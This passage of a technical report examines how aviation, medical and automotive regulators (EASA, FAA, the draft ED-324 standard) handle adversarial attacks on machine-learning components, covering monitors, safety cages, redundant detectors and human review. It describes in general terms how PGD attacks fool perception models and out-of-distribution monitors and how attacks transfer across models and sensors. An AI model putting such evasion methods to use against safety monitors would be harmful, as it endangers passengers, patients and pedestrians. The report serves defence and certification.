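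EASA points out that both bounds concern averages. Suppose the runway finder misplaces the runway in 0.5% of test images, so its error rate in service should be at most 1.5%. Suppose also that a certain pattern on the ground always makes it fail. As long as nobody has laid that pattern beside a runway, it does not affect the average, and the 1.5% bound is correct. If somebody lays it there, the system fails on every approach to that runway. The bound does not apply to these inputs because they do not come from the distribution that the team sampled.

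EASA lets the applicant take account of how later processing can reduce the error rate. For example, the runway finder could ignore a single frame that disagrees with the frames before and after it. This helps against intermittent errors but not against a pattern that stays in view, like the one on the pedestrian's printed coat.

EASA also cautions applicants who duplicate a function for reliability to check that the two items make uncorrelated errors. Testing on ordinary images is not enough, because adversarial examples often transfer between networks. Applicants should also measure how often an attack designed for one network also works on the other.

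### The cap on criticality

In aviation, the development assurance level (DAL) sets how rigorously an item must be developed, from A, where a failure may be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. EASA will at first accept only applications in which the learned component contains no DAL A or B items. EASA says this is because there is little operating experience with its guidance and it does not yet have accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data has no labels, the highest level allowed is DAL D.

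Air traffic systems have their own scale of software assurance levels, and EASA excludes levels 1 and 2. Its comparison of the scales lists level 2 alongside DAL C, which airborne systems may use, so the limit is one step stricter for air traffic systems.

Under this cap, the runway finder could show advice to a pilot who can see the runway and has other instruments. It could not be the only source of guidance for a landing in thick fog, where an undetected error could destroy the aircraft. An attacker who fools it in clear weather would add to the pilot's workload and might cause an aborted landing, but could not cause a crash without also deceiving the pilot.

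An advantage of the cap is that it does not depend on anyone's choice of attack. However, it relies on the safety assessment, in which engineers decide how bad a failure would be. They usually consider a failure on one aircraft, but a pattern beside a busy runway could affect every arriving aircraft with the same model within an hour. Several crews aborting their landings at once would be a bigger problem for air traffic control than one. An applicant should consider this before settling on a level.

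EASA says it will revisit the limit once it has more experience. Most of that experience will come from flights that nobody attacked, so a good record would be weak evidence for relaxing the adversarial tests.

### The MLEAP project

EASA knew in 2024 that many of its objectives lacked a proven method. It managed a two-year research project to find such methods, called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), which the EU funded through its Horizon Europe programme. When it published the final report, EASA (2024) said the project had covered whether data is representative, what can be guaranteed about generalisation, and the robustness of models and learning algorithms. The researchers assessed methods and tools on complex aviation use cases and proposed a practical version of the W-shaped process.

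Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis did the research. According to the consortium's slides, which EASA published, Numalis sells software that measures robustness and uses formal methods, and provides an editor for international standards on AI robustness. Numalis has relevant expertise, but it would benefit if authorities came to expect formal analysis.

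MLEAP influenced Issue 02's advice about data more than its advice about attacks. EASA took several methods from the project's interim report for checking whether a data set is complete and representative. One measures the complexity of the samples to find regions where the team probably has too few samples. For LM-13 and IMP-10, EASA wrote only that it expected to refine its suggestions with the project's results. The final report came out later, and EASA plans to use it in drafting rules and in its work on ED-324, an industry standard that was still a draft in October 2026, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026).

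Even with a good tool, EASA would have to decide which disturbance sets it will give credit for and how many failures it will tolerate at each assurance level.

### NPA 2025-07

EASA has begun to turn the concept paper into rules. It published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and opened it for comment for three months. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and it offers guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025).

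On its page for the proposal, EASA describes the text as detailed specifications in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. That section includes Article 15, which lists attacks and could come to affect aviation through this proposal. An applicant that now treats adversarial cases as a suggestion in a concept paper may later have to address them under aviation law.

EASA's first proposal on AI is a general framework for all of aviation, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists technical robustness among the framework's subjects. EASA told Halldale, a training magazine publisher, that a second proposal would connect the framework to existing aviation regulations. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) gave 2026 as the planned date for the second proposal. EASA lists affected rules in many areas, including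 pilot licensing, air traffic management, aerodromes, drones and information security. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the agency was still moving towards requirements for each domain.

### Proposed Issue 03

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) announced that the draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. The draft also covers Level 3 systems, which may operate with a person watching remotely or with nobody present.

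Robustness matters more at Level 3. If an attack makes the runway finder give the wrong location, a pilot can check by looking out of the window. In a Level 3 aircraft that lands itself, the same error could go straight to the controls, and a remote supervisor might have only the same camera picture. Reinforcement learning adds a different difficulty because a model that controls an aircraft affects what its sensors measure next, so a team has to test how an attack develops over a whole manoeuvre instead of one image at a time.

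The proposal may also relax the rules on assurance levels. In Issue 02, EASA ruled out lowering the level for items within a learned component. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, describes a new idea called "net safety benefit". If a system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower its required level by one step. An EASA board would decide, and it could not grant the reduction where a failure could be catastrophic.

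There is a good case for this, because a system that prevents many accidents and occasionally causes a minor one is worth having, and excessive demands could keep it out of aircraft. But the benefit is an average over ordinary flights and does not measure how easily someone could fool the system. In Issue 02, some objectives become optional for the applicant at lower assurance levels. EASA should make sure that lowering the assurance level because of accident statistics does not also reduce the adversarial tests.

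According to mefby, EASA would also let developers gather evidence in "shadow operations", in which a system runs in real conditions without influencing them. A shadow trial of the runway finder would be a good source of natural disturbances, but it would show how the model handles an attack only if the developer staged one.

### Applications and approvals

Developers have started to work with the guidance. In the November 2025 slides *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller mentions "first applications" and research partnerships as sources of EASA's use cases. His examples include systems that detect other aircraft, runways, debris and obstacles on drone delivery pads. Many use cameras, for which robustness is hardest to prove.

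*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) concerns a component that is probably easier to verify, because it presumably uses a modest number of flight measurements. Engineers could therefore define the set of disturbances in physical units, as they did for ACAS Xu. The paper cites EASA's guidance, a method for computing certified robustness, and earlier work on preserving a model's behaviour when engineers implement it on board.

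*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a September 2026 conference, summarises the agency's work for Asian and Pacific authorities and names no learned component that it has approved (EASA, 2026). The use cases in Issue 02 are demonstrations, not approvals, and their developers applied the guidelines only in part. There is therefore no public example of EASA accepting an applicant's adversarial tests or rejecting them as too weak.

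The conference paper also suggests questions that an authority might ask an applicant, including whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions and how the applicant verifies robustness. Cyber threats appear only under monitoring after the system enters service. An authority that relied on these questions alone could approve the runway finder without asking whether anyone had tested it against deliberate attempts to fool it.

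## The FAA's case-by-case approvals and the joint aviation standard

EASA wrote general objectives first and is applying them to projects as they arrive. The FAA approves simple learned components one project at a time and plans to write general guidance from that experience. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer call these approaches "top-down" and "bottom-up". The FAA's approach has so far produced little on adversarial inputs. Its plan for AI does not mention adversarial examples, and the standard that industry is drafting for both authorities leaves out information security.

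### Issue papers

US rules for aircraft equipment are broad. A system must perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024), the FAA expects these rules to be adequate for models that do not learn in service. But there is no generally accepted way to show that a learned component complies with them.

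An issue paper fills that gap for a single project. The applicant describes its novel design, the FAA sets out its concerns, and they agree on what evidence will show compliance. Each new applicant must reach its own agreement. The FAA intends to turn the lessons from several issue papers into position papers on particular uses of AI, and eventually into advisory circulars, which describe acceptable methods for all applicants.

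That plan may be running late. The FAA aimed to have a draft policy memo on machine learning by the end of 2024 and its first position papers in early 2026. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts, though the FAA may have already finished the memo or dropped it. A bipartisan bill in Congress would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving issue papers, according to *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026).

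### The Collins cruise-level function

The clearest public example of an issue paper for a learned component comes from Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude to the pilot, who decides whether to follow the advice. The function uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation.

Collins deliberately chose a function with little potential for harm. Bad advice might waste fuel, but the pilot can ignore it, so the function is rated DAL D, the lowest level at which a failure has any safety effect. Kyle Ford of Collins told a conference panel that the goal was to test the certification path itself, and that the company worked with the FAA for over a year (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

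Collins began by submitting a white paper. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it covered:

- the network's design, intended use and ODD
- the training data, how Collins collected and selected it, and the training procedure
- test results showing that the trained model met its requirements, including those for accuracy and reliability

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, number SP06883WI-Q. The paper applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. Collins could not claim a lower level of assurance on the grounds that the network was only one part of a larger program.

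Neither Bezzecchi and colleagues nor Ford gives several details another applicant would want: the network's inputs, its size, its pass marks and the method Collins used to check it across the input range. Neither mentions a test against an attacker. Both accounts come from the applicant's side, since Cofer works for Collins.

Older slides by Cofer (2023), *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, give some idea of what the evidence probably looked like. They include "Optimal Flight Level" in a chart of possible aviation uses. Cofer explained that developers of DAL D software mainly have to test that it meets its requirements, and that they provide very little about how it works inside and nothing about unintended functions. For a neural network, he suggested adding the ODD, the training and verification data, and a basic description of the architecture. Collins's white paper covered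 much the same list, so the FAA probably treated the network largely as a black box.

That is reasonable for advice about altitude. An attacker could make the advice worse by falsifying the network's input data, such as the wind forecast if the network uses one. The network would then correctly calculate the best altitude for the wrong wind, and the pilot could still reject the advice.

### Checking a small network across its whole input range

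Cofer describes methods that can cover nearly every input a small network might receive, though he does not say which Collins used. One is to test the network on a dense grid of inputs. Suppose a cruise-altitude network takes four numbers: weight, temperature, wind and remaining distance. With 100 values for each, the grid has 100⁴, or 100 million, points. A computer that runs the network a million times a second would finish in under two minutes. Calculating the correct answers with the slower conventional algorithm, at a thousandth of a second each, would take about 28 hours.

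The grid leaves gaps between its points. Engineers can close them if they can prove how steeply the output may change. Let K be the steepest slope for one input anywhere in its range, and h the distance between neighbouring grid values. No value is further than h/2 from a tested one, so with n inputs the output at an untested point differs from the output at the nearest tested point by at most

K₁h₁/2 + K₂h₂/2 + … + Kₙhₙ/2.

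If the recommended altitude changes by at most 0.5 feet per kilogram and the tested weights are 100 kilograms apart, weight contributes 25 feet to this sum. That error hardly matters because cruising levels are normally 1,000 feet apart.

Another method is input quantisation, which replaces each input with the nearest one from the training data before the network runs. If engineers have tested the network on every training input, it can never receive an untested one, even from an attacker. The system loses some accuracy, which Cofer thinks is acceptable for some simple systems.

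Neither method works for cameras. Eight inputs with 100 values each would take the same computer about 317 years, and a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has more than 10³⁰ possible versions. The Collins approval is therefore weak evidence that the FAA and an applicant could agree on a runway finder.

### The six properties the FAA wants measured

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA expects applicants to write requirements based on these characteristics and then provide specific evidence that the deployed system meets those requirements. The table explains each characteristic, with invented requirements for a cruise-altitude function.

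| Property | Meaning | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output matches the expected output in the development data | Within 200 feet of the conventional algorithm |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Never recommends an altitude above the aircraft's limit |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions | Average error below 100 feet on new flights |
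| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | 95% confidence that a recommendation is within 300 feet |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | At most 0.5 feet per kilogram of weight |
| Data completeness | Whether the development data covers all valid inputs | Data for every combination of weight and temperature bands |

The FAA has not turned these expectations into a rule. Bezzecchi and colleagues give no minimum values, so an applicant presumably has to negotiate them in its issue paper.

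None of the definitions mentions an attacker. The definition of behaviour could lead engineers to overlook one, because it places unintended behaviour outside the ODD, even though a hostile pattern beside a runway on a clear day is inside it. Cofer uses a broader definition that includes large changes in output after small changes to an input. He links these changes to adversarial inputs.

### Why low sensitivity may not stop an attacker

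Sensitivity is the property closest to adversarial robustness. An engineer can measure it by changing one input a little and recording how far the output moves. An attacker can change every input at once, choose the direction of each change and pick the situation in which the model is weakest. For a model f that produces a number, the attacker's best result is the largest value of

|f(x + d) − f(x)|

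over every input x in the ODD and every disturbance d within the bound.

In a network with four inputs, the two measurements are fairly close. If a small change to any one input moves the recommended altitude by 10 feet, random changes to all four typically move it by about 20 feet, and the worst combination moves it by about 40.

An attacker can move a camera-based runway finder's estimate much further than random changes of the same size would, because an image contains so many pixel values. Suppose that changing any one value by one brightness step moves the estimate by a millimetre, which most engineers would consider low sensitivity. If the model is roughly linear over such small changes, random one-step changes to all 150,528 values of a 224-pixel-square colour image would typically move the estimate by 39 centimetres, while changes chosen by an attacker would move it by about 150 metres.

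An applicant could therefore meet a strict sensitivity limit with a model that is easy to fool. The FAA could prevent this without adding a seventh property by asking for the largest change in output over a stated set of disturbances. The applicant would then have to estimate that change with attacks or bound it with a proof.

### The draft joint standard

Aircraft makers sell in both the United States and Europe, so they want one set of evidence that satisfies both the FAA and EASA. They already have this for conventional airborne software, because both authorities accept DO-178C. A joint committee of SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE is writing a counterpart for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The committee formed in 2019, and its first document was SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021),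 which examined whether existing standards suit machine learning.

The draft standard covers a "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models and the data processing they need. Developers follow a W-shaped process like EASA's and build the trained model into ordinary software or hardware under the existing standards.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gives the limits of the first issue. It covers aircraft and air traffic systems, but only models trained on labelled data that do not learn in service. Its limits on criticality differ slightly from the ones EASA set in Issue 02:

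| | Draft ED-324/ARP6983 | EASA, Issue 02 |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne systems | DAL C or lower | DAL C or lower |
| Air traffic software, where level 1 is the strictest | Level 2 or less strict | Level 3 or less strict |
| Training on unlabelled data | Not covered | DAL D at most |

A supplier of air traffic software could thus follow the standard at level 2 and still have a component that EASA will not yet accept. The FAA sets no fixed limit in its roadmap but wants to begin with less critical functions.

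An attacker can sometimes do considerable harm through a system with a low DAL. The FAA suggests that on small drones DAL D may be appropriate even for systems whose failure could lead to loss of control. That makes sense for accidents, since a small drone carries nobody, but an attacker who can bring down drones at will could choose where they fall.

### Leaving security to another group

The committee excluded information security from the first issue of the standard. In July 2025 it approved a separate security subgroup, which was still writing its charter a month later and planned to start by looking for gaps in existing guidance. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists a draft report that will assess security concerns. Such a report may not lead to required tests for a long time. The committee published its general statement of concerns in 2021 and was still drafting the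 resulting standard more than five years later.

The US aerospace industry's trade association, AIA, warns in *Securing Artificial Intelligence Machine Learning Aviation* that the standards under development protect against unintentional errors but not against attacks. It calls it "imperative" to include cybersecurity in their first issue.

The AI committee has an argument for waiting, because aviation already has specialist security standards and, according to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*, the group that writes them is helping the committee. But that group does not expect to finish revising its standard on airworthiness security methods until 2029, and manufacturers may well put learned components into service before then.

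Some tests under the new standard could still reveal adversarial examples. In a 2023 outline of the process, Cofer included checks for stability under small disturbances, which a developer could carry out with projected gradient descent or a formal proof. Without a threat model, however, the safety team has no reason to test larger changes that an attacker might make, such as placing a sheet of printed fabric beside the runway.

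The standard is also late. SAE's first ballot closed on 7 April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. SAE International and EUROCAE then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. In late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. It expected to finish a companion document with worked examples by the end of June 2027, instead of the second quarter of 2026 as once planned. EASA was already worried that the standard would arrive too late to support its new rules.

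### Process or finished product

The FAA's more basic objection is that the draft pays too much attention to how developers build a model and too little to evaluating the model that goes into the aircraft.

Trung Pham, the FAA's chief scientific adviser on AI, explains the reasoning in slides that he describes as an engineering perspective. He argues that a component's requirements come from the surrounding system and do not depend on how the developer builds the component, so verification should not depend on how it is built either (Pham (2025), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*). For example, a recommended altitude is equally good or bad whether a neural network or a conventional formula produces it. Ford made a similar argument on behalf of Collins.

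Adversarial examples strengthen the FAA's case. A team can document every image and training run and still produce a model that a faint pattern will fool. The records won't reveal this weakness, so somebody has to attack the finished model or try to prove that no such pattern exists.

SAE International and EUROCAE defended their approach at an FAA meeting in August 2025. Their objectives become stricter as the consequences of failure get worse, and the limit on criticality keeps an unfamiliar technology out of the most dangerous functions. They also call the standard performance-based because a model has to meet stated thresholds. The draft therefore includes evidence about the product, so the dispute is partly about emphasis.

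The best argument for examining the development process is that it's hard to know when a neural network has been tested enough. With ordinary software, engineers check how much of the code their tests run. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all of a neural network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. An authority also needs the development records to tell whether near copies of training images in the test set have inflated the score.

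The most useful evidence against an attacker depends on the attack. For evasion, the FAA is right that the finished model matters most. Process records are more useful against data poisoning because ordinary tests miss backdoors. Records of who supplied and edited the data at least give an investigator a place to start. Pham himself wants developers to protect the integrity of their data for future audits.

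The FAA is also studying, with NASA, a method called the "Overarching Properties" that could combine both kinds of evidence. An applicant argues that it has defined the right intended behaviour, that the system implements it correctly, and that anything else the system does is harmless. Paul, Prince and colleagues try this on an AI system that helps align an aircraft with a runway. Attack tests would fit naturally into the argument about harmlessness, the property the FAA regards as hardest to assure for AI.

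If the two authorities cannot agree, manufacturers may have to prepare separate evidence for each, and Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that the cost would keep some useful components out of aircraft. A House bill before the U.S. Congress would require the FAA to plan how to determine, for each project, the "maximum extent possible" to which an applicant can rely on an industry standard, though the FAA would still make the final decision. If the FAA accepts ED-324 while it still excludes security, the agency should use issue papers to ask for the missing attack tests, at least for components that rely on cameras.

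## Operating limits, monitors and backup systems in place of robustness

An applicant that cannot show its model resists attack can still argue that a successful attack would not hurt anybody. The chance that an attack causes harm is the chance that it fools the model, multiplied by the chance that the rest of the system then lets the wrong output through. Because so many defences have been broken, a cautious developer assumes the first probability is close to 1, so the second has to be very small.

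EASA already reasons this way about software tools. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that an AI tool may not need qualification (aviation's formal evidence that a tool is trustworthy) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Without that check, people who rely on the output need evidence about the tool itself.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, gives general guidance on building such systems but, as a technical report, sets no requirements. ISO/IEC favor an architecture that tolerates failures over improving the AI alone. They describe three options: a conventional backup that takes over from the model, a supervisor that limits the model's output, and several models that vote.

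### Keeping attackers away from the input

The simplest measure is to use the model only where attackers cannot reach its inputs or would gain little by changing them. A hospital could run the stroke detector on an isolated network, with the scanner in a locked room. Collins chose an advisory function, so a pilot can ignore bad advice, and EASA's criticality cap similarly limits the harm.

ISO/IEC advise developers to analyse who could attack a system and who would be harmed. Developers can sometimes omit protection if attackers could harm only themselves. For example, an app that reads its owner's test strips might not need protection, as long as no doctor or insurer relies on the result.

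Restricting physical access does not stop an authorised employee from attacking the system, and a taxi company cannot restrict access to public roads. Access restrictions can also lapse without any change to the model. If a hospital connects a previously isolated network to a remote reading service, a safety argument that relied on that isolation no longer holds. The manufacturer should therefore write the access conditions into the operational design domain (ODD) and make somebody responsible for checking them.

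### EASA's rule for inputs outside the domain

Operating limits help only if the system can tell when it has left them. EASA addresses this in MOC-SA-01-3, one of the suggested means of compliance in Issue 02. It distinguishes the ODD of the learned component from the operational domain (OD) of the whole system around it, and expects applicants to need one or more of the following:

- monitoring that detects when an input is outside the ODD or the OD
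- functions that let the component keep delivering its intended behaviour outside the ODD
- functions that keep the system safe outside the OD

Suppose the runway finder's camera model needs 3 kilometres of visibility, but the landing aid as a whole can work down to 1.5 kilometres because it also receives a radio beam from the airport. At 2 kilometres, the monitor rejects the camera image and the landing aid uses the beam. At 1 kilometre, the landing aid cannot work. EASA then expects an alert and a procedure, which could be for the pilot to abort the landing.

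Monitoring for conditions outside the operating domain works well for fog, but it works against an attacker only if the monitor classifies the attack as outside the domain. To catch printed fabric beside the runway, the monitor would have to detect that the image itself is unusual.

### Why four numbers are easier to check than an image

A boundary check for a cruise-altitude network with four inputs needs eight comparisons, two for each input's lowest and highest permitted values. Engineers can read the whole check and test it completely, but it does not detect a false wind speed within the permitted range.

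The same check is useless for a camera because any pixel can legitimately have any brightness from 0 to 255, so even random static passes. EASA acknowledges that monitoring can be much more complicated for images and language, and suggests an out-of-distribution detector, which scores how closely an input resembles the training data and rejects inputs with low scores.

Monitors that measure the distance to the nearest training image do not detect attacks well either. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attack that changes every value in a 224-by-224 colour image by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 12. A cloud that darkens every value by 0.1 moves it about 39. A monitor with a threshold high enough to accept the clouded image will therefore also accept the attacked one.

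Most practical detectors instead use a neural network's outputs or internal values, which creates another weakness. The National Academies explain that networks learn only the features they need for their training task. If a new object differs from the training data only in a feature that the network ignores, the detector will treat the object as familiar. Engineers can test a detector on unusual inputs that they kept out of training, but before deployment they can only assume that these represent the unusual inputs it will encounter in use. An attacker can choose a kind of input that the engineers did not test.

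### Attacking the monitor

An attacker can also run projected gradient descent (PGD) against the monitor's score. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) measured how well this works on networks trained to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10. It applied 40 steps of PGD to unfamiliar images from six other collections, including house numbers and textures, to make them score as familiar.

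One study compared existing detectors with its own method, ROSS, which adds random noise to 25 copies of an image and scores each copy. ROSS uses the median score and the spread of the scores, because scores for unfamiliar images tend to vary more. The table shows how many attacked images got through when each detector was set to accept 95% of familiar images.

| Detector | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
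|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its top answer | 92.6% | 99.3% | 99.99% |
| PRO-fDBD, the strongest earlier method tested at 8/255 | 61.8% | 93.4% | 99.5% |
| ROSS-fDBD, the strongest new variant | 51.1% | 60.5% | 82.0% |

At 8/255, the simplest detector scored a familiar image higher than an attacked unfamiliar one only 3.76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ROSS-fDBD raised this to 58.81%. With CIFAR-100, which has 100 types of object instead of ten, the best ROSS variant reached only 44.72%.

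Even these figures probably overstate ROSS's robustness, because the attacks followed the gradient of the underlying score and did not account for the added noise. An adaptive attacker would average the gradient over many noisy copies, the approach that defeated defences based on random resizing. Even without any attack, one variant of ROSS accepted 45.8% of unfamiliar images at the same setting.

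Another approach is to train the network on adversarial examples. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that this improved on the previous best defence. Stoica and colleagues accept that such training may work better against stronger attacks, but it requires retraining the model, whereas a developer can add ROSS to one that is already trained.

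PGD can also make familiar images look unfamiliar to a monitor. An attacker could use this to make the runway finder reject every image, or to make a taxi stop repeatedly in traffic. A stricter threshold makes such false alarms easier to cause. ISO/IEC note that resilience to attack can conflict with functional safety, as it does here. The backup has to be safe even if an attacker triggers it at the worst moment and as often as they like.

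### Limiting the output

A supervisor can limit the damage from an attack without recognising it. ISO/IEC describe a "safety cage", a conventional function that keeps a model's output within safe bounds. For the runway finder, the cage could compare the camera's estimate with a position calculated from satellite navigation and an airport map. If that position is accurate to 10 metres and the cage allows a difference of up to 20 metres, the final error cannot exceed 30 metres, whatever pattern an attacker lays on the ground.

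This is a strong argument for a certifier because it does not depend on the choice of attack, but it relies on the satellite position, so an attacker who can also broadcast false satellite signals could move both estimates together. The cage also limits how much the model can contribute. If the developer narrows the allowed difference to 1 metre, the output mostly repeats the satellite position, leaving little reason to have the camera. ISO/IEC also warn about this.

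A moving machine's monitor must act while the machine can still reach a safe state. A taxi travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 14 metres to stop under hard braking. If its monitor correctly rejects the camera image, but only when a pedestrian is 10 metres ahead, the taxi cannot stop in time.

### The arithmetic of a second channel

A developer can add a second, independent detector so that both must fail before anyone is hurt. If each detector misses 1 person in 1,000 and the misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same person is 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million.

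Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a person half hidden behind a van. If p is the miss rate of each detector and b is the shared fraction, the chance of a joint miss is

bp + ((1 − b)p)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081,

or about 1 in 10,000. Shared causes account for more than 99% of the joint misses. Adding the second detector has made the system ten times better instead of a thousand times better, and a third detector with the same weakness would add almost nothing. Reducing the shared fraction to 1% would help much more, cutting joint misses to about 1 in 91,000.

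The driverless taxi met its target only because its engineers assumed that lidar and radar would miss just one in 10,000 of the people the camera missed. If those sensors missed one in 10 instead, the taxi would be 1,000 times as likely to fail to brake.

Engineers can measure how often redundant detectors fail together from natural causes with a fairly modest test. In 100,000 encounters, each detector would miss about 100 people. Independent detectors would almost never miss the same person, while detectors that share a tenth of their misses would have about ten misses in common. ISO/IEC recommend verification and simulation to show that redundant networks have no common causes of failure.

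This test gives little information about attacks. If an adversarial pattern fools one detector in 90% of attacks, and half of those attacks also fool the other, both detectors fail in 45% of attacks. Even if attackers use the pattern in only one encounter in 10,000, they cause 45 joint misses per million encounters, compared with one under the independence calculation.

### Why an attack on one model works on another

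ISO/IEC report that adversarial examples generally carry over well between model architectures. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that this happens because models trained for the same task learn similar functions, so the same change to an image shifts their outputs in the same direction. Attackers can also practise on the many trained models available to download.

A simple calculation shows how little similarity this requires. Take two models that each multiply n input values by weights and add the results. All the weights have the same size m, but their signs sometimes differ between the models. An attacker who knows only one model changes each value by e to lower its score. This also lowers the other model's score wherever the signs agree, and raises it elsewhere. If the signs agree for a share s of the values, the other model's score falls by

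(2s − 1) × e × m × n.

With 60% agreement, this fall is a fifth of the fall in the directly attacked model. For a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, it is still about 78 times the typical effect of random noise of the same size as the attack perturbation.

An attacker with copies of both models can lower both scores without relying on transfer, by changing only the values for which the signs agree. If the signs agree half the time, as they would by chance, each score still falls half as far as it would in an attack on that model alone. A differently trained backup therefore protects mainly against attackers who don't have a copy of it.

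ISO/IEC suggest creating diversity by using different teams, training data, labelling rules, hardware and sensors, but they warn that diversity does not always give enough protection against adversarial attacks. An attack built against one model can also fail against another, as most of the altered traffic signs did when researchers tried them on commercial cars. The developer should test whether attacks on one of its two models also work on the other, and should also attack both together.

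### Cameras and lidar under attack

Using different sensors is a better way to get independence, because changing the pattern printed on a coat need not change the shape that lidar measures. How much this helps depends on how the car combines the data. In late fusion, separate detectors process the camera and lidar data, and the car compares their results. In early fusion, software attaches image features to the lidar points and a single network makes the decision, so an attacker has only one model to fool. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) cites evidence that disturbing a single sensor can mislead a fusion detector.

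Even with late fusion, the number of detectors an attacker must fool depends on the rule for combining their results. If the taxi brakes when either detector reports a person, an attacker must fool both to hide somebody but only one to make the taxi brake unnecessarily. If the taxi brakes only when both report a person, the reverse is true.

Attackers can also choose an object that affects both the camera and the lidar. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which 3D-printed objects evaded every camera-and-lidar detector tested. In a 2022 study, false lidar signals compromised all eight perception algorithms tested, including some that also used a camera. *Agent-OBJ* describes software that designs such objects using only the detectors' confidence scores, so the attacker does not need their parameters.

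In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) tried to make camera and lidar data both show an object that was not there. They added a false pedestrian to 200 recorded street scenes and a false car to another 200, each 20 to 40 metres ahead, by inserting an image patch and a matching cluster of lidar points. An early-fusion detector reported 166 of the pedestrians and 176 of the cars, an overall success rate of 85.5%.

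That figure is less alarming than it looks because it comes from edited recordings, not attacks on physical sensors. The false objects were also made from real cars and pedestrians in other scenes, so a detector that rejected them would probably miss real people too. On a road, the attacker would need to project an infrared pattern and inject lidar signals within about a tenth of a second of each other, keep both aligned as the car moves, and overcome sunlight. The experiment shows that this kind of fusion offers little protection against an attacker who can do all that, but it didn't measure how often anyone could.

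There is little published evidence that sensor fusion stops attacks. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found only six that attacked the fusion stage. Sixteen proposed defences using several sensors or fusion, but often did not test them against the attack in question. A taxi company that relies on lidar to compensate for a vulnerable camera needs to run that test itself.

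### A person who decides

A person is an excellent second channel against faint pixel changes, because changes too small to notice rarely affect human judgement. A radiologist who reads the altered scan can still find a stroke that the model missed. This protection disappears if radiologists read only the scans that the model flags, because an attacker who hides a stroke from the model then also keeps the radiologist from seeing the scan.

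People are much less reliable when the attacker changes what the image appears to show. Radiologists missed many of the fake mammograms made by Zhou and colleagues and misdiagnosed nearly all the altered scans in the CT-GAN study. Neither study tested pilots or drivers, who may have only seconds to decide.

The model's answer can also influence the person. EASA warns that operators may trust an AI system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses 5% of strokes, but misses 15% when the software has reported a clear scan. If the software misses 2% of strokes, the two together miss 0.3%. If an attacker makes the software report a clear scan every time, the radiologist misses 15%, three times as many as without the software.

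Monitors can direct people's attention to suspicious cases, but only those they mark as uncertain. In the fraud-detection study that Vassilev and colleagues describe, one in 46 of the web pages marked as uncertain was an adversarial example. Reviewing those pages is feasible, but it cannot reveal attacks that made the detector misclassify a page with high confidence.

EASA expects systems that act under human oversight to have an override, but having one does not show that the user will know when to use it. An applicant that relies on human review should test that review as it would any other safeguard, by mixing altered cases into the reviewers' normal work, showing them the model's wrong answers, and counting how many they catch in the time they would have in practice.

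## General-purpose models inside devices, cars and aircraft

The stroke detector, the pedestrian detector and the runway finder each perform one task, and their developers chose the training data. A developer can instead start from a general-purpose model that another company trained for many tasks, which regulators often call a foundation model. Large language models are the best-known kind, and vision-language models accept images as well as text. The applicant is still responsible for the finished product but has less knowledge of the model and less control over it.

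### What the applicant cannot see or control

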